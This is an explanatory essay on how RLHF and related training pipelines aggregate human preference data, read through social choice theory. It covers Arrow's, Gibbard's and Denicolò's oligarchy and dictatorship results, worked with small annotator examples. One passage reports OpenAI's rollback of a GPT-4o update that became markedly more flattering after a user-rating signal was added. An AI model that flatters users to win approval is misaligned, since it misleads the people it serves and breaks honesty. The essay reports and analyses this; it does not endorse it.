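# Does Aggregating Human Preference Data for AI Training Concentrate Influence in Small Groups?

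## How human preference data is combined, and what counts as concentrated influence

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, acquire most of their knowledge by learning to predict text. Developers settle much of how a model should behave later, in post-training, including how blunt to be, when to refuse, and whether to take sides. One of their tools is preference data, which records which of two or more responses a person liked better. The usual way to train on this data, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), combines many people's judgments into one score and trains one model to produce responses that score higher.

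People disagree, so at some point in this process one person's preference loses to another's. Social choice theory, the study of how groups reach decisions from their members' votes or preferences, has produced theorems about this since Kenneth Arrow's in 1951. Some of them prove that whole classes of methods for combining preferences leave all power with one person, or with a group whose members each hold a veto. This raises the questions of whether those theorems describe AI training and, if they don't, whether influence becomes concentrated in some other way. Both answers depend on how training uses a single judgment.

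### From one comparison to a trained model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to lend a brother £2,000. The developer samples two responses to that prompt from the current model. Response *a* says to go ahead and put the terms in writing. Response *b* sets out considerations on both sides and leaves the decision to the user. An annotator, a person whose judgments the developer uses in training, reads both and picks *a*. This adds one entry to the dataset, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, represent as a triple of the prompt, the preferred response and the other response. The triple doesn't identify the annotator. Pooled training fits one model to everyone's triples together, without recording who made which.

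Next the developer trains a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a number. The standard assumption linking those numbers to people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(*a* beats *b*) = σ(r_a − r_b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r_a and r_b are the two scores. If r_a is 1.5 and r_b is 0.5, the difference is 1, and the predicted chance that an annotator picks *a* is 73%. A difference of 0 gives 50% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both scores does not change the prediction. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the annotator's actual choice. With a difference of 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose *a* and 1.31 if the annotator chose *b*. Training adjusts the scores to make the total penalty as small as possible.

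Suppose three annotators judge the pair and two prefer *a*. If the dataset contains nothing else, the penalty is smallest when the predicted probability is 2/3, which makes r_a − r_b equal to ln 2, or about 0.69. The result would be the same if one indecisive annotator had judged the pair three times and picked *a* twice. Halpern and colleagues describe the underlying assumption that conflicting preferences are noisy readings of a single truth. This assumption is harmless when people agree and only make occasional mistakes, but when they disagree, the fit combines their preferences by some rule, whether or not anyone chose it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same point about labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors: the trained model follows an implicit rule for combining those labels, not society's preferences.

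In the last step, the developer trains the language model (the policy) to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. In the idealized solution that Halpern and colleagues give, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the response's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose *a* and *b* started out equally likely and *a* scores ln 2 higher. With β = 1, the trained model favours *a* by two to one, just as the annotators did. With β = 5, the ratio is 2^5, or 32 to 1, and *b* appears about 3% of the time, even though one third of the judgments favoured it. Anyone who claims that training gives people influence in proportion to something therefore has to specify the stage at which the proportion holds.

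Direct preference optimization, a common alternative, omits the separate reward model. It uses the relation just given to express each response's reward through the ratio of its new probability to its old one, then fits those probabilities directly to the comparisons. According to *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024), the developer also doesn't need fresh samples from the language model during training.

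### What human comparisons do in current training

In the basic method, the comparisons supply the whole reward. By 2025 they were one of several inputs, at least at OpenAI and Anthropic, the two laboratories whose documents describe this most plainly.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company first trains a model on exemplary answers written by humans or existing models, then uses reinforcement learning with reward signals from a variety of sources. These signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they fit the Model Spec, the company's public statement of intended behaviour. According to OpenAI, the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. An update to GPT-4o, then the model in ChatGPT, had added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and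 the model became noticeably more flattering. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes made at the same time had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company started withdrawing the update three days after release. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published days before *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, had presented the same thumbs ratings as a way to teach models to apply the Model Spec.

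The weights a developer chooses can override a majority of annotators. In a hypothetical case, human comparisons put *a* ahead of *b* by 0.69, which reflects a two-thirds majority of the annotators, and another signal puts *b* ahead by 0.5. If the developer weights the two at 30% and 70%, the total favours *b* by 0.14.

Anthropic still pays for human comparisons in 2026. Its *Claude Opus 5 system card*, from July 2026, lists "preference selection" among the jobs it gives to crowd workers, along with safety evaluation and adversarial testing. But the stated aim of post-training is behaviour that matches Claude's constitution, a written account of the values the model should have. In January 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude itself uses the constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses, a job done by annotators in the basic recipe. This is generally called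 AI feedback. In the original version, as Conitzer and colleagues explain, a model receives a prompt, two responses and some written principles, and its probability of preferring each response becomes a training label for the reward model.

Grading rubrics are another source. In the procedure that *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes, someone breaks quality down into explicit criteria, a language model judges each one, and a formula combines the results into one reward. *JudgmentBench* (2026) calls rubrics and preferences the two dominant forms of supervision in fields where nobody can check the answer mechanically. In fields such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, developers can reward correctness directly. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists several open recipes that do so.

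It is unclear how much of the final behaviour depends on human comparisons, and neither OpenAI's account of its training nor Anthropic's passage on crowd workers gives a figure. But written principles still require combining preferences, since people have to write and approve them. Halpern and colleagues remark that a constitution is itself a product of preference aggregation, at a higher level. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports that dozens of employees have contributed text, that anyone in the company can propose changes, that a cross-functional group approves the final version, and that public feedback has led to many revisions.

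### Three annotators and three responses

Social choice theory has precise terms for these ideas. The definitions below follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, with small changes to suit a choice among options. The earlier example now includes a third response, *c*, which declines to advise and suggests seeing a financial adviser. Three annotators rank all three responses.

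| Annotator | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | *a* | *b* | *c* |
| Ben | *a* | *b* | *c* |
| Chloe | *b* | *c* | *a* |

The table is a **profile**, the list of everyone's rankings. The set {*a*, *b*, *c*} is the **agenda**, the options the group chooses from. An **aggregation rule** is a procedure that turns any profile into a chosen option or set of options. Majority voting on each pair is one such rule. Here it chooses *a*, which beats both *b* and *c* by two to one. The Borda count is another rule, in which each annotator gives two points to the best response, one to the middle and none to the worst. Under this rule, *a* and *b* tie for first with four points each, and *c* gets one.

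**Unanimity** requires that if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the rule doesn't choose the less preferred one. All three annotators put *b* above *c*, so *c* must not win. **Anonymity** requires that exchanging two people's rankings leaves the result unchanged. If Ben and Chloe swap rankings, both rules give the same results as before. A rule that always picks Chloe's favourite fails, because the swap changes its choice from *b* to *a*.

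**Independence** is harder to satisfy. It requires that the group's ranking of two options depend only on how people rank those two against each other. Suppose Chloe comes to dislike the refusal and now ranks *b*, then *a*, then *c*. She still prefers *b* to *a*, and nobody else has changed their ranking. Yet the Borda count now gives *a* five points and *b* four, so her opinion of *c* has broken the tie between *a* and *b*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a fifteen-voter example in which one person changes the winner by reordering other options, and it notes that almost all familiar voting methods that use rankings of three or more options violate independence.

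Pairwise majority voting satisfies independence but can fail to produce a coherent ranking. Suppose Ana keeps her ranking of *a*, *b*, *c*, while Ben ranks *b*, *c*, *a* and Chloe ranks *c*, *a*, *b*. Then *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c*, and *c* beats *a*, each by two to one. Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule can accept every possible profile, always return a coherent ranking, satisfy unanimity and independence, and avoid having a dictator, a single person whose strict preferences settle every pair. Later theorems about oligarchies show that even when less coherence is required, a group still holds vetoes.

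### How well the vocabulary fits the pipeline

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) shows how a vote corresponds to a feedback pipeline. The table follows that mapping and extends it to independence and anonymity.

| Social choice | Feedback pipeline |
|---|---|
| Voter | Annotator |
| Option | A prompt together with one response to it |
| Profile | The pooled list of comparisons |
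| Agenda | The prompts and responses that the developer sends out for comparison |
| Aggregation rule | The procedure that fits the reward model |
| Chosen option | A score for every possible response |
| Unanimity | A response that everyone prefers gets the higher score |
| Independence | The score gap between two responses depends only on people's preferences between those two |
| Anonymity | Exchanging two annotators' preferences leaves all scores unchanged |

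Dai and Fleisig treat each prompt-response pair as a single option because a reward model has to score any response to any prompt. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) also treats them this way.

The comparison with elections is weakest in the profile row. In an election each voter typically ranks every candidate. In a feedback pipeline, as Dai and Fleisig stress, each annotator sees only a small part of the options, each option reaches only a few annotators, and nothing guarantees who judges what. Assigning the comparisons differently can change the result a lot, even if no one's opinion changes. Suppose each annotator in the first table of rankings judges a single pair. If Ana compares *a* with *b*, Ben compares *b* with *c*, and Chloe compares *c* with *a*, then *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c* and *c* beats *a*, and a Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses equal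 scores. If Ana instead compares *a* with *c*, Ben *a* with *b*, and Chloe *b* with *c*, the same method puts *a* first, *b* second and *c* last.

The options also match those in an election only loosely. A ballot lists a handful of candidates, and the winner is one of them. A language model could give a practically endless number of responses, of which annotators compare a small sample, and the trained model may produce one that nobody compared.

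Aggregating preference data also involves generalization, which has no counterpart in ordinary voting. Halpern and colleagues distinguish three directions: from the responses people judged to new responses, from the chosen prompts to new prompts, and from the annotators to the wider population. Ana's verdict on lending money may shift the scores of answers about lending a car, though nobody was asked about that. Dai and Fleisig therefore rewrite unanimity for this setting. If every person in the population would favour one response over another by more than some margin, the favoured response must score higher by more than that margin, even when neither response appeared in the data. They think other conditions translate badly or matter less. For example, they consider strategyproofness, the property that nobody gains by misreporting their preferences, less pressing when there are so many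 options and the output is a score.

The theorems can still be relevant, and Dai and Fleisig want the conditions reworked, not dropped. But applying a theorem about rules that take in complete profiles to a procedure that never receives one requires further argument.

### Four meanings of "influence"

A claim that training concentrates influence can mean at least four things, and the small example keeps them apart.

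One is being **decisive**. A group is decisive if its shared strict preference for one option over another always keeps the other from being chosen, whatever everyone else wants. Under majority voting on a pair, any two of the three annotators form a decisive group, but no single annotator is decisive. Ana gets her favourite in the first profile because Ben agrees with her, but that doesn't make her decisive, since she couldn't guarantee the result if he disagreed.

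A person with a **veto** can block an outcome but can't impose one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rule that ranks one option above another only when everyone agrees. In the first profile, everyone agrees only that *b* is better than *c*, so *a* and *b* both remain. Chloe, who was outvoted two to one, has kept *a* from being the sole choice but can't remove it. An **oligarchy** is a decisive group in which every member has a veto, and under this rule it consists of all three annotators. The technical term therefore doesn't imply a small group, so proving that an oligarchy exists doesn't by itself show that power is concentrated.

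**Label share** is the fraction of all comparisons that one annotator or group supplied. Suppose people who think like Ana supply 80 of 100 comparisons between *a* and *b*, and people who think like Chloe supply the other 20. The fitted gap is ln 4, or 1.39, in favour of *a*. If the two groups swapped preferences, it would be 1.39 in favour of *b*. Pooled training weights every comparison equally, so it treats people equally only if they each contribute the same number. In the encyclopedia's terms, it resembles a weighted vote, and weighted votes with unequal weights violate anonymity. A larger share doesn't necessarily give someone more power over which response comes out ahead. When three people hold 40%, 35% and 25% of the labels on a pair, any two of them outweigh the third, so the person with 25% has as much of this power as the person with 40%. The larger share affects only the size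 of the gap.

Finally, someone can influence the result without providing any labels by **setting the agenda**, which means deciding which options people compare, and in what order or how often. Halpern and colleagues set out a known result that an idealized Bradley-Terry fit, with unlimited data and a free score for each response, ranks responses by how often people prefer them to a randomly drawn rival. In the first profile, the top response therefore depends on how often the developer draws each one, even when the annotators' opinions stay the same. If the developer draws all three equally often, *a* and *b* tie. If *c* makes up half of the draws and the others a quarter each, *b* ranks first, winning 71% of its comparisons to about 63% for *a* (counting a response drawn against itself as a tie). If *c* makes up a tenth of the draws and the others split the rest evenly, *a* leads *b* by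 59% to 48%.

### Three views of where influence goes

One view is that the theorems apply to AI training, so any method that combines preferences consistently must give power to a single person or a group of veto holders. A second is that pooled training doesn't meet the theorems' conditions and gives people influence according to their share of the labels. A third is that power lies with whoever chooses which options are compared and who is asked, however the labels are combined.

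These views partly answer different questions. The theorems are about decisiveness and vetoes, the argument from pooling is about label share, and the third view is mainly about the agenda. A pipeline with no dictator or small oligarchy could still have a few annotators who supply most of the labels and one company that picks every prompt, and someone who checked only for dictators would miss both.

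The first two views also contradict each other on whether pooled training meets the conditions of the theorems. Independence is the most important condition here, because Conitzer and colleagues take the general lesson of the literature after Arrow to be that avoiding dictators, oligarchies and vetoers requires weakening it. The second and third views disagree about how much annotators can still decide once someone else has fixed the prompts, the responses and the weight of their labels, which is largely an empirical question.

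## The case that consistent aggregation creates an oligarchy

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, argues that a developer has no democratic way to combine annotators' rankings of a model's outputs, even if the annotators match its users perfectly and each ranks every possible output. If the aggregation rule satisfies unanimity and independence and always returns a coherent ranking, Arrow's theorem implies that a single annotator holds all the decision-making authority. Mishra adds that giving all the power to two annotators would also be undemocratic, even though it would formally satisfy Arrow's ban on dictators. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* cites this argument among its sources on whose preferences a trained model follows.

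In Mishra's example, the winner depends on the voting rule. Of the annotators, 30% rank three outputs 1, 2, 3, another 45% rank them 2, 3, 1, and the remaining 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. Output 2 wins if only first choices count. But if a runoff drops output 3 and passes its supporters' votes to their second choice, output 1 wins with 55%. (Mishra's text matches each winner with the wrong rule.) Pairwise majorities produce no overall winner because they form a cycle: 1 beats 2 with 55%, 2 beats 3 with 75%, and 3 beats 1 with 70%. Mishra wants developers to publish the rule they use and to build models for narrower groups of users.

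Muandet (2022), in *Impossibility of Collective Intelligence*, reaches a parallel result for learning algorithms in general. The data comes from several "environments", which may be people, demographic groups or hospitals. Each candidate model has a risk in each environment, a number for how badly it performs there, and the algorithm picks the best models from whatever set of candidates it receives. Muandet imposes four requirements:

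- If one model has a lower risk than another in every environment, the algorithm prefers it.
- The choice between two models depends only on how they compare with each other in each environment.
- Rescaling one environment's risks, by adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number, changes nothing.
- Choices from larger and smaller sets of candidates are consistent with each other.

With three or more environments, the only algorithm that meets all four conditions minimizes the risk in one environment, regardless of the risk in the others. If the environments are annotators, the annotator whose risk is minimized is a dictator.

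The argument depends heavily on the rescaling requirement, which rules out adding up losses. Suppose model *f* has risks of 1 and 2 in two environments, and model *g* has 2 and 1.5. Model *f* has the lower total, 3 against 3.5. Multiply the second environment's risks by four and *g* has the lower total, 8 against 9, although both environments still rank the models as before. Muandet defends the requirement by asking whether a new diagnostic system brings the same improvement to a hospital in Baltimore as to one in Thailand. If nobody can answer, the sizes of the gaps between models can't be compared across environments, and only the rankings can be used. Anyone who thinks the gaps are comparable can drop the requirement, and Muandet accepts that other algorithms then become possible.

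### From Arrow's dictator to Gibbard's oligarchy

Both arguments rest on Arrow's theorem and require the aggregated result to be fully coherent. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) states the theorem for rules that choose from any set of options someone might present. No such rule can satisfy unanimity, independence, the absence of a dictator and the weak axiom of revealed preference together. In effect, the last axiom requires the group to choose as one person with a complete ranking would. If the rule chooses *x* from a set that also contains *y*, then whenever it chooses *y* from another set containing both, it must choose *x* as well.

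That is a lot to require of a group. Frederic Schick proposed requiring less by dropping the assumption that a group's indifference is transitive. The loan example, in which Ana and Ben rank the responses *a*, *b*, *c* and Chloe ranks them *b*, *c*, *a*, shows why this might be reasonable. If the group prefers one response to another only when everyone does, and every other pair counts as a tie, then it is indifferent between *a* and *b* and between *a* and *c*, yet it prefers *b* to *c*. Its strict preferences never form a cycle, so it can always name at least one best response.

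*Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (Gibbard 2014), written in the 1969–70 academic year, shows that if a group's strict preferences are transitive, even if its indifference is not, and Arrow's other conditions hold, the rule is an oligarchy. Gibbard calls it a "liberum veto oligarchy", after the old Polish parliament in which one deputy could stop a bill. A unique set of people gets its way on every pair of options where its members all agree, and the whole group is indifferent where they disagree.

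Another option is to keep full transitivity and let the group leave some pairs unranked. According to *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness* (Duddy and Piggins, 2016), John Weymark proved in 1984 that this also produces an oligarchy. When its members disagree about a pair, the pair is left unranked instead of tied. If the group's ranking must be both fully transitive and complete, the result is again Arrow's dictator.

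### One fixed set of options

*Fixed Agenda Social Choice Theory* (Denicolò, 1989) describes Arrow's theorem as concerning a rule that chooses from every non-empty subset of the options. One can easily object to applying these results to AI training, because a developer with one set of candidate responses doesn't need choices from its subsets, let alone consistency among them.

The objection has force because some familiar rules are not consistent between sets. Kretz and Puppe (2025), in *Arrovian Independence and the Aggregation of Choice Functions*, a working paper from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, show this with the Borda count. Two voters rank *x*, *y*, *z*, two rank *z*, *x*, *y*, and three rank *y*, *z*, *x*. If a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, *y* wins with 8 points to 7 for *z* and 6 for *x*. Without *z*, though, *x* beats *y* by four votes to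 three. Arrow's original independence condition requires only that the choice from a set depend solely on rankings within that set. The Borda count meets this condition if the points are recounted for each set, but it violates consistency between the sets. Kretz and Puppe trace a long confusion on this point back to Arrow.

Vincenzo Denicolò's theorems answer the objection by assuming a fixed agenda, meaning that the rule chooses only from the whole set of options. There must be at least three options, and the rule must accept every possible profile of preferences and return one or more options. Duddy and Piggins (2020) present these theorems alongside a result of their own in *A Foundation for Pareto Optimality*.

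The three conditions in the table all concern an option that the rule has left out, and are easiest to state in terms of blocking. One option blocks another if the way people rank those two is enough to make the rule leave the second out, however the rest of their rankings change.

| Condition | What has to block the option left out | Result when unanimity also holds |
|---|---|---|
| Denicolò's independence | Every chosen option | A dictator |
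| P-independence | At least one chosen option | An oligarchy that can force options into the chosen set |
| Weak independence | The chosen option, if there is only one | An oligarchy |

Denicolò proved the first and third results, and Duddy and Piggins added the middle one. Each condition in the table implies the one below it.

The Pareto rule shows the difference between "every" and "at least one". It leaves out an option only if some other option is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. With Ana, Ben and Chloe, it keeps *a* and *b* and leaves out *c*. Response *b* blocks *c* because all three people prefer *b*, but *a* doesn't block it. If Chloe came to like *c* best, the rule would keep *c*, even though nobody had changed their ranking of *a* against *c*. The Pareto rule therefore satisfies P-independence but not Denicolò's stronger condition. The Borda count fails even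 weak independence, since Chloe's opinion of *c* can decide whether *a* wins alone or ties with *b*.

Even with a fixed agenda, the theorem needs a substantive independence condition. Arrow's original condition imposes no restriction when there is only one set to choose from, since the choice may depend on every ranking within that set. The pairwise conditions in the table are therefore needed in its place. Duddy and Piggins justify P-independence with two premises. The first is that a rule leaves an option out exactly when the group strictly prefers some chosen option to it. The second is that this group preference depends only on how people rank the pair. Someone who doubts that a group has preferences between pairs of options, beyond a procedure for choosing, can reject the first premise and therefore the theorem.

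### Why decisive groups shrink

The oligarchy proof has two main steps. Duddy and Piggins assume P-independence in both, but weak independence is enough because each step ends with a single chosen option.

The first step is to show that a group decisive for one pair of options is decisive for all pairs. Suppose a group is decisive for *x* over *y*, meaning that the rule never chooses *y* when all the group's members strictly prefer *x*. Take two more options, *w* and *z*, and a profile of rankings in which the members order the four *w*, *x*, *y*, *z* from best to worst. Everyone outside the group also ranks *w* above *x* and *y* above *z*, but may rank *w* and *z* either way. Everyone ranks all other options below these four.

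Unanimity excludes *x*, because everyone prefers *w*, and *z*, because everyone prefers *y*. It also excludes all the further options. The group's decisiveness excludes *y*, so the rule must choose *w* alone. By weak independence, *z* is then never chosen when people rank *w* against *z* as they do here. Only the group's members had to prefer *w* to *z*, so the group is decisive for *w* over *z* too. Much the same reasoning covers pairs that share an option. Annotators who could always settle whether the model recommends the loan or stays neutral could therefore settle the choice between any other pair of options on the list.

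A developer therefore can't spread power by letting different people control different questions. Amartya Sen's theorem on individual rights, which Mishra also applies to feedback training, gives a related result without an independence condition. Suppose Ana alone decides between *x* and *y*, and Ben alone decides between *z* and *w*. Ana ranks the options *w*, *x*, *y*, *z*, and Ben ranks them *y*, *z*, *w*, *x*. Ana prefers *x* to *y*, which rules out *y*, and Ben prefers *z* to *w*, which rules out *w*. Both prefer *w* to *x* and *y* to *z*, so unanimity rules out *x* and *z*, and no option is left.

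In the second step, the overlap of two decisive groups turns out to be decisive too. Take this profile, again with all further options at the bottom:

| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Only in the first group | *x* above both *y* and *z*, which may come in either order |
| In both groups | *z*, then *x*, then *y* |
| Only in the second group | *y* and *z*, in either order, above *x* |
| In neither group | Any order of *x*, *y* and *z* |

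Everyone in the first group prefers *x* to *y*, which rules out *y*, and everyone in the second prefers *z* to *x*, which rules out *x*. The rule therefore chooses *z* alone. Only the people in both groups had to prefer *z* to *y*, so they are decisive for *z* over *y* and, by the first step, over every pair. Any two decisive groups must also share at least one member. If they didn't, one could rank *x* above everything else while the other ranked it below everything else, which would again rule out every option.

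Everyone together forms a decisive group because of unanimity. The overlap of all decisive groups is the smallest decisive group, and every other decisive group contains it.

This step rules out majority voting. With three annotators, any two are decisive under majority rule. The pair Ana and Ben and the pair Ben and Chloe share only Ben, so Ben would have to be decisive alone. But Ana and Chloe are also decisive together, and their pair doesn't include Ben. This contradiction is another form of the majority cycle in the earlier example.

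The last step is to show that each member of the smallest group has a veto. Suppose Ana belongs to it and prefers *x* to *y*, yet the rule chooses *y* alone. By weak independence, the rule won't choose *x* as long as nobody changes their ranking of *x* against *y*. Let everyone rank a third option, *z*, above *y*, and let the people who don't share Ana's preference for *x* over *y* also rank *z* above *x*. Unanimity excludes *y*, and *x* is still excluded, so the rule chooses *z* alone. Only the people who don't share Ana's preference had to rank *z* above *x*, so they would have to be decisive without her. That is impossible because she belongs to every decisive group.

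### What the oligarchs can do

Knowing who the oligarchs are doesn't determine what the rule chooses. Duddy and Piggins show this with two people who rank three options, one as *x*, *y*, *z* and the other as *z*, *y*, *x*. The Pareto rule keeps all three, because no option is worse than another for both people. A different rule takes everyone's first choices and removes any that another first choice Pareto-dominates, which leaves only *x* and *z*.

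The two people form an oligarchy under both rules, but the rule based on first choices excludes the compromise, *y*, which neither person ranks last. The Pareto rule has to include *y* because of a property Duddy and Piggins call forcing: *y* must be chosen if, for every other option, at least one oligarch prefers *y* to it. Here one person prefers *y* to *z* and the other prefers *y* to *x*. Forcing follows from P-independence but not from weak independence.

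Denicolò's stronger independence condition rules out any sharing of power. Suppose Ana and Chloe are the only two oligarchs. Ana ranks the loan responses *a*, *c*, *b*, and Chloe ranks them *b*, *a*, *c*. Both prefer *a* to *c*, so the rule does not choose *c*. Ana's veto prevents *b* from winning alone, and Chloe's veto prevents *a* from doing so, so the rule chooses both *a* and *b*.

Next, Ana moves *c* to the top of her list, giving *c*, *a*, *b*, and Chloe moves it to second place, giving *b*, *c*, *a*. Neither has changed her ranking of *b* against *c*. Since the rule chose *b* and left out *c* before, it still cannot choose *c* under Denicolò's independence. Both now prefer *c* to *a*, so it cannot choose *a* either. That leaves *b* alone, which Ana can veto. The same argument works for any larger oligarchy, split into two camps, so only an oligarchy with one member can satisfy the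 condition. This is the fixed-agenda version of Arrow's theorem.

### How small the group has to be

Mishra worries about one or two people holding all the power. Under weak independence or P-independence, the proof does not limit the size of the oligarchy, and if the rule is anonymous, the oligarchy must include everyone. Anonymity means that exchanging two people's preferences never changes the outcome. If the oligarchy left someone out, swapping that person with a member would therefore give a second decisive group of the same size, but the proof allows only one smallest decisive group.

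Duddy and Piggins go further and show that only the Pareto rule meets four conditions. The first two are P-independence and anonymity (equal treatment of individuals). The third is a stronger unanimity condition, which excludes an option if another is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. The fourth requires the rule to keep both or neither of two options if everyone is indifferent between them.

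Requiring unanimity often leaves the choice between two options undecided. Suppose each of 100 annotators independently has a 95% chance of preferring *a* to *b*, which is about as close to consensus as feedback data is likely to get. All 100 will prefer *a* only 0.6% of the time. In the remaining cases, a few dissenters, or a single annotator who clicked the wrong button, will keep *a* from excluding *b*.

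In a passage that Duddy and Piggins quote, Gibbard calls a liberum veto oligarchy "a terrible way to govern a large group". He objects that a small oligarchy can get its way whatever anyone else wants, and that the slightest controversy paralyses one that includes everyone.

A rule can avoid the indecision by always naming exactly one option, but then the oligarchy has only one member, a dictator. Suppose there were two oligarchs. One ranks *x* first and *y* second, the other ranks *y* first and *x* second, and everyone else also ranks these two above all other options. Unanimity excludes the other options. One oligarch can stop *y* from winning alone, and the other can stop *x* from winning alone, so the rule has to return both, which a rule that always names one option can't do. Weak independence and Denicolò's independence, listed in the table, become the same condition when the rule always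 chooses one option.

This is the best argument for applying the theorems to chatbots, because a chatbot has to send one answer. But needing one answer leads to one dictator only if the rule itself must pick that answer using only pairwise rankings. If the rule returns *a* and *b* and the developer picks between them, the annotators keep their vetoes and the developer gains the final choice. Choosing between *a* and *b* by lottery would also avoid a dictator.

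If everyone judges the same pairs and the developer discards their names, exchanging two annotators' preferences changes nothing, so no annotator can be a dictator. The dictatorship result therefore implies that the pipeline must violate one of the other conditions, not that one annotator's labels decide everything. For pooled training, the obvious candidate is independence. Halpern and colleagues describe using the conditions this way in alignment research, to find which desirable properties a training method provably lacks.

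Paralysis is also avoidable if the group's preference can come in degrees. Duddy and Piggins discuss a proportional rule, in which the degree of the group's preference for *x* over *y* depends on the share of people who prefer *x* to *y*. With Ana, Ben and Chloe, the group prefers *a* to *b* to degree 2/3 and *b* to *c* to degree 1. Everyone is still an oligarch, but with only a weak veto. Chloe can keep the group's preference for *a* over *b* below 1, but she can't bring it down to 0 by herself.

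Whether graded preferences avoid the strong veto depends on how transitivity is defined for them. Duddy and Piggins show that the strong veto returns under one family of definitions, while another allows a weak veto. They think a large oligarchy with weak vetoes need not be undesirable. Such a rule is closer to a reward model's scores than one that treats 99 votes to 1 as a tie.

### How little coherence the result needs

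If indecision and dictatorship are both unacceptable, a group might try to avoid them by being even less coherent. For a fixed agenda, *Collective choice rules with social maximality* (Duddy and Piggins, 2022) finds that Arrow's assumption of a full ranking is far stronger than his result needs. Two requirements can replace it. At least one option must be maximal, meaning that the group strictly prefers no other option to it, and the group must strictly prefer every maximal option to every option that isn't maximal. With four or more options, the second requirement can be weakened.

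The second requirement is that the group strictly prefer every winner to every loser. Ana, Ben and Chloe fail it if, as a group, they prefer one response to another only when all three agree. Their maximal responses are *a* and *b*, but the group doesn't strictly prefer *a* to the losing response *c*, because Chloe disagrees. Without the second requirement, anonymous rules become possible again, and Duddy and Piggins characterize those that treat all options alike and return a complete group preference. So for a fixed agenda, a good part of the dispute is about whether each loser must be beaten by every winner or by at least one.

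Kretz and Puppe consider varying agendas and also require less coherence from individuals. For every set of options, each person reports which ones they would accept, and the group must likewise decide which ones it accepts. Under their independence condition, which is stronger than Arrow's, whether the group accepts *x* from a given set may depend only on who accepts *x* from that set. They also assume that extra support never hurts an option, and that if everyone's choices are identical, the group adopts them.

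The results depend on which consistency requirements both the individuals and the group must meet. Contraction consistency means that an option chosen from a set is also chosen from any smaller set within it that still contains that option. Expansion consistency means that an option chosen from each of two sets is also chosen from the two combined. Requiring both produces a dictator. Expansion consistency alone comes close to the same result. With four or more options, it gives one person full control over the group's choice from every set except the complete one. In the complete set, that person can force options into the group's choice but can't necessarily keep them out.

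Oligarchies arise when expansion consistency is replaced with the requirement that removing options the group didn't choose creates no new winners. The group then accepts any option that at least one oligarch accepts. If everyone counts equally, the group rejects an option only when everyone rejects it. When the two people rank the options *x*, *y*, *z* and *z*, *y*, *x*, the group chooses *x* and *z*, as it does under the rule based on first choices.

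The Pareto rule fails this version of independence. It keeps *y* for these two people, although neither would choose *y* from the three. If the second person's ranking changes to *z*, *x*, *y*, both people prefer *x* to *y* and the rule drops *y*, even though neither has changed their verdict on *y*. Kretz and Puppe think this casts doubt on the usual description of such rules as aggregating preferences independently. They acknowledge that their condition is demanding and suggest that independence among options within the same set may be unnecessarily strong.

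Without any consistency requirement between sets, a rule can avoid both a dictator and vetoes. Under a quota rule, the group accepts an option if a certain share of people accept it. The quota can't be a majority, because if three people each accept a different option, the group would have nothing to choose. For 100 people and three options, the highest quota that always leaves something to choose is 34, since at least one option must have that many supporters. For ten options, it is 10. Once there are at least as many options as people, the highest workable quota is one person, and the group again rejects an option only if everyone does. The responses a language model could give far outnumber any pool of annotators, so a quota rule over all of them would be no more decisive than an oligarchy of everyone.

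## What follows when a unanimous preference can be overridden

The oligarchy proof relies on unanimity throughout, so dropping that condition seems to be a way to avoid an oligarchy. A developer could also have good reasons to drop it, since every annotator might prefer a fluent answer that is wrong.

### Wilson's theorem

In 1972 Robert Wilson showed that letting a group override unanimous preferences gains little if the group must still produce a complete and coherent ranking. He kept independence but replaced unanimity with non-imposition, which requires that for any two options *x* and *y*, at least one profile leads the group to rank *x* at least as high as *y*. *Complete Characterization of Functions Satisfying the Conditions of Arrow's Theorem* (Mossel and Tamuz, 2018) describes the rules that remain when there are three or more options and the rule must accept every profile. Either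 the group is always indifferent between all options, or it always follows or always reverses one person's strict preferences.

An inverse dictator is a person whose preferences the group always reverses. If Ana is one and ranks the loan responses *a*, *b*, *c*, the group ranks them *c*, *b*, *a*. In the original profile, all three annotators prefer *b* to *c*, but the group still ranks *c* first. Anonymity requires a rule to treat annotators alike, which excludes both dictators and inverse dictators, so a rule that also satisfies anonymity can only be indifferent about everything.

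The result is so close to Arrow's because independence and non-imposition together almost imply unanimity. *A note on social choice theory without the Pareto principle* (Malawski and Zhou, 1994) proves that a rule satisfying both conditions is always indifferent, follows every unanimous preference, or reverses every unanimous preference.

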